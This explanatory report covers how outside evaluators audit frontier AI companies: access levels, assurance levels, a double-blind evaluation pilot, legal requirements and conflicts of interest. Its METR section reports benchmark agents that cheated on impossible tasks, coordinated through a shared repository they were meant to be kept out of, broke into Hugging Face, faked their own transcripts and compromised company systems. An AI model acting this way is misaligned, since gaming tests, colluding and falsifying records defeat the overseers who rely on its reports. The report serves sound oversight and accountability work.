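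Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of the risk by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving testers temporary accounts and logging everything they do. They consider the second of their three levels of access clearly feasible for companies now. Some more ambitious methods would let testers run calculations on a model without seeing its secrets, but these are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use on large models.

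A developer could also offer a switch that turns down a model's evaluation awareness, without revealing how it works. The tester would have to trust the developer's description of it, but could run the same tests with it on and off. If misbehaviour rose sharply with the switch on, the tester would know not to rely on the original results. If nothing changed, either awareness wasn't affecting the results or the switch didn't work, and the tester would need access to the activations to find out which.

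## How third-party audits have worked in practice

Suppose the company behind the pharmacist's assistant says that its staff review every report of a dangerous answer within 24 hours. To check this claim, an outsider would need to see the company's log of error reports and talk to the people who handle them, because nobody can check it by asking the assistant questions.

An auditor could pick 60 reports from the log at random. If staff reviewed all 60 in time, the 3/n rule for clean trials puts the share of late reviews at no more than about 5%. To check whether the log is complete, the auditor could ask several hospitals what they had reported and look for those reports in it. The auditor then has to judge whether all this evidence supports the company's claim and sign the conclusion, so that people know whom to blame if it is wrong.

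*Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post on LessWrong, separates producing facts from judging evidence because the two jobs need different skills. A security expert who tries to break into a company's computers produces a fact about its security. Someone who assesses the whole company has to weigh many such facts, and the post suggests that the company should supply most of them. The reliability of the assessment therefore depends on how thoroughly the auditor checked what the company supplied.

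### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and cost | What a reader may believe | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1: limited** | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | The auditor found no glaring problems in the system it examined | The auditor took the company's word for a lot, and may have missed abilities that need skilled elicitation |
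| **2: moderate** | Months, $1 million or more | Direct evidence supports the conclusion, and customers are using the model that the auditor examined | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, secret training runs, or fraud |
| **3: high** | Several years, several million dollars a year | The conclusion is very likely true, and the auditor would notice important changes | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditor's monitoring |
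| **4: very high** | Continuous, several million dollars a year | The conclusion holds even if the company tries hard to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That finding applies to one system and one set of tests. At level 2, the auditor might report that it had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. This would also give readers evidence of how the company behaves, at least in the areas the auditor sampled.

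In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 the best anyone had achieved. They recommended level 2 as the next goal for the leading companies. They thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if companies and governments invested heavily. Level 4 uses ideas from arms control verification, where each side assumes the other may cheat.

Brundage and colleagues want each audit conclusion to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change, for example when the company replaces the underlying model. They also call for an accreditation scheme and a body to audit the auditors. Without such a scheme and body, a hospital has to look at what an auditor did instead of relying on the level the auditor claims.

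### AVERI's pilot

Miles Brundage also founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit. He writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it mainly promotes auditing and runs pilot projects, and doesn't aim to become a regular auditor.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for an AI developer and the holder of a private benchmark to keep their secrets from each other. Its 2026 pilot aimed to stop the developer from training on the benchmark's questions, without making the developer hand over its model's weights.

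The audit used an *enclave*, a protected computing environment in which the hardware encrypts everything in memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. After both sides check the enclave's attestation of its software, the developer loads its weights and the tester loads its questions. Each side can hide parts of its code from the other, but the hidden parts may use only approved functions that can't send data out. The test starts once both sides approve it.

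AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, with questions from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private questions. OpenMined, a nonprofit, makes the software that coordinates the testers and the model's owner. Its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that an earlier trial, in 2024, used only public material.

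The method worked, and Trask and colleagues report that it added less than 5% to the computing required. Agreeing on contracts and reviewing each other's code was the slow part. AVERI graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report, but nobody published a score, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The public therefore did not learn how safely Gemini had answered. The pilot is evidence that one auditing tool works on a small model, but unlike a full audit, it did not examine Google's safety practices.

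*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that Google cannot see the tester's questions. Trask and colleagues, several of whom also work at Google, are more cautious in their technical report. AVERI knew and accepted that it could not inspect all of Google's code or restrict all of it to approved functions. Outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matches the published source code, and Google's own services sign and verify the attestation. The enclave still protects well against questions leaking into training by accident, but someone who suspects Google of cheating on purpose would want these gaps closed before trusting it.

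### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three researchers investigate at its offices. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They published their findings on August 26 in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

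The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a particular weakness. For an estimated 30–40% of the programs, this is impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and discovered they could leave one another messages in a software repository they all used. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

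The agents' written reasoning suggests they attacked mainly to learn how ExploitGym was scored. They had already worked out the secret codes that prove a successful break-in, but they believed the scorer would read their records and reject a code obtained in the wrong way. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

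#### How the researchers checked the evidence

OpenAI planned a two-day visit and first provided about 285 transcripts (records of what an agent did and wrote), which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A company that chooses the evidence can mislead an investigator without altering any of it. The researchers pointed out what was missing, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. It then provided 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board.

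The researchers checked whether this set was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts were missing. An auditor makes the same kind of check by asking hospitals which errors they reported.

The extra visits also let the researchers correct a mistake. They had taken "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages, for a phase of a project. On the third visit they learned that it usually meant an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others.

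Some agents had learned to fake parts of their own transcripts, which weakens the evidence. The researchers found faked commands in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The faked commands they found were small, obvious tests, and more skilful faking would have been harder to spot.

The researchers also had only six days to review more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which was too much to read themselves. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol made up differences between two sets of transcripts and described one agent's malicious act too charitably. The researchers noticed these errors but expect they missed others, and they could not rule out that the model had misled them deliberately.

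#### What the researchers could not examine

The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark had contributed. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. It also excluded everything after July 13, although the agents went on to compromise some of OpenAI's own systems.

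About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't rerun the situation with one detail changed to see whether the model would attack again. They could ask for more data from OpenAI's infrastructure but could not collect it themselves.

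The most serious limit was probably that the investigation left out training. METR had earlier argued that such investigations should focus on the agents' motives and on how training and deployment produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI published its own report on the same day as METR's. According to MINT Research, OpenAI found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model, and that the behaviour "was subsequently reinforced". This may be the best explanation of the break-in, but it comes from OpenAI alone. The three researchers hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their remit.

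MINT Research also reports that Apollo wants outsiders to examine training runs, including unfinished versions of a model, because bad behaviour may appear partway through training and be hidden by the end. Apollo hopes to do this work itself.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how the research model was trained. METR states that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but the statement is specific and would badly damage METR if it proved false.

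The researchers admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their decisions in drafting the report, but they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, by law if necessary.

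The investigation is strong evidence of what the agents did, because the researchers saw the messages and tested whether their data was complete. It gives outsiders little evidence about whether OpenAI has fixed the cause.

### Whether companies act on the findings

A safety finding doesn't protect anyone if the company ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 reports on frontier AI by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. In it, Stephen Casper and three colleagues counted 1,120 findings, of which 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a safety hazard. They classed 179 as significant risks.

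They found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of those 179 findings, or 86%. A response counted only if the company had publicly described a particular measure, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings but took binding action in only one case.

The 86% doesn't show that companies did nothing about those findings. Suppose an outside tester discovers that the pharmacist's assistant recommends a dangerous pair of drugs, and the company fixes the problem within a day but writes only "improved medication safety" in its release notes. The study would count this as no response, because the company neither described the fix nor credited the tester. Companies may also keep quiet about a repaired security hole so that attackers don't learn from it, or they may have decided the finding was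 wrong or already withdrawn the model.

The 86% is therefore more of an upper limit on the share of findings that companies ignored than an estimate of it. It is a much better measure of how often the public can confirm a response. The other 25 cases may not all be reassuring, since a company can announce a safeguard that doesn't work.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes requiring a company to document and justify what it did about each finding, and to submit this to the verifier and an oversight body. The verifier would then test the system again and check that the repair hadn't broken anything else. The public could learn whether the repair had worked even if the company kept the details of a security hole confidential.

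### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

An auditor that depends on a company for money or future work has a reason to be lenient. *FLARE-AI* (2026) calls an evaluator under contract to the company a *second party* and reserves *third party* for an independent one. Companies and journalists often call both kinds third-party evaluators, so it helps to check who is paying the evaluator.

| Evaluator | Money or credits from AI companies |
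|---|---|
| METR, at OpenAI | No payment, but about $400,000 in credits to use OpenAI's models for the investigation |
| AVERI | No cash from frontier companies or their executives, but credits from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Anthropic pays for the work directly |

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture, a consulting firm, also runs a joint business group with Anthropic. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that evaluators who work inside a company should have no other significant business with it. Accenture seems not to meet that standard. Its findings could still be right, but a favourable report from Accenture is weaker evidence than the same report from an organisation with no stake in the result.

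Free credits create a milder conflict of interest, because an investigator who needs such favours has some reason to stay on good terms with the company. METR's researchers could not have analysed the transcripts in time without the credits. OpenAI also limited how fast they could use its model, and eventually raised the limit to ten times the original rate.

Auditors will find it hard to keep refusing payment if audits cost millions of dollars each. MINT Research reports two alternatives that Brundage has raised. The industry could pay into a common fund, or companies could pay for audits without choosing the auditor. The second option prevents companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

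Companies currently choose which outside organisations evaluate their models. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. On the same day, it offered "wide-ranging access" to the organisation that had investigated OpenAI's incident. That organisation may be just as rigorous, but an evaluator can't easily demand more time or data from a company that can replace it.

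Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, auditors who interview staff now have to consider whether those staff feel free to answer.

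If a company can suppress a bad report, the absence of bad reports is hardly evidence that the company is safe. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends letting companies redact only narrowly defined sensitive information. The evaluator would keep control of the text and say whether any redaction affects the conclusions. At OpenAI, METR said whether redactions affected its conclusions but did not have full control of the text.

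*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes giving customers more detail about an audit's findings than the public gets. The pharmacist's hospital, for example, would learn how the assistant performs on its own wards without seeing the developer's trade secrets. The developer and the oversight body would receive the full findings.

*Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omitted the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the access they had. Readers could judge audits more easily if reports included these facts.

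### Evaluators inside the companies

An *embedded evaluator* works inside a company, with employee-like access to its systems, staff and documents. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026. One person spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. Charnock and colleagues count the OpenAI investigation as the second such assessment.

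On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. On September 29, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits them, among other things, to working with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A company could keep that pledge with a brief level 1 audit.

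Charnock and colleagues recommend much more extensive audits, with evaluators who stay permanently, publish detailed reports at least every three months, and take serious unresolved problems to the company's board. The evaluators would examine how the company monitors its internal agents, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models behave as intended. They would also get any other information they request, unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse.

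Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) draws an important distinction between the access an evaluator has and the evidence the evaluator produces. If an evaluator spends three months inside a company and reports no serious problems, readers learn little unless they know what the evaluator looked for. If the evaluator had an agent attempt 40 forbidden actions and the company's monitors caught 38, readers would have evidence that the monitors catch most actions of that kind, and would know that they miss some. The evaluator could run this test with far less access than an employee has.

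Embedding can also make evaluators less independent, because someone who works beside a company's staff for years may come to share their assumptions. Few organisations can supply people who have the right skills. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators who see a great deal with a larger group of outside auditors who see less but are more independent. It is better to have both, since outsiders can look for problems that the insiders have stopped noticing.

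The developers are more reserved about outside assessments than the September promises suggest. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says these assessments are particularly valuable when a model is near a dangerous level of capability, when a safeguard is new, or when a test needs specialised or classified knowledge. It also accepts that outsiders can confirm a company's claims and add independence, but recommends using them "where appropriate". Charnock and colleagues found similar wording in the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

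Companies have good reasons to be selective about outside assessments, such as the shortage of skilled evaluators and the need to protect trade secrets. But if a company decides when to have one, outsiders can't tell whether it skipped an assessment because the risk was low or because it expected a bad result. A legal duty to have outside assessments would remove that doubt.

### What the law requires

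| Rule | Who must follow it | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that have signed it | Qualified independent evaluators must test models, with some exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | No compulsory audit, but developers must report certain serious incidents |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | A yearly independent audit from January 1, 2028, with a published summary |

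Charnock and colleagues quote Appendix 3.5 of the EU Code's safety and security chapter, which requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" conduct model evaluations. This requirement covers tests of a model, not an audit of the whole company. One exception applies when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one.

SB 53 would not have forced OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The break-in happened during a benchmark evaluation, and nobody was hurt. The outside investigation happened because OpenAI agreed to it.

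SB 315, which Illinois' governor signed in July 2026, goes furthest of the three. Section 10(d) requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with that section. Among other duties, the section makes them publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

A compliance audit checks only whether a company followed its own framework, which is less than most readers will want to know. If the framework required one test a year for dangerous cyberattack abilities, an auditor could confirm that the company had run the test. The auditor would not have to decide whether one test a year was enough, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it.
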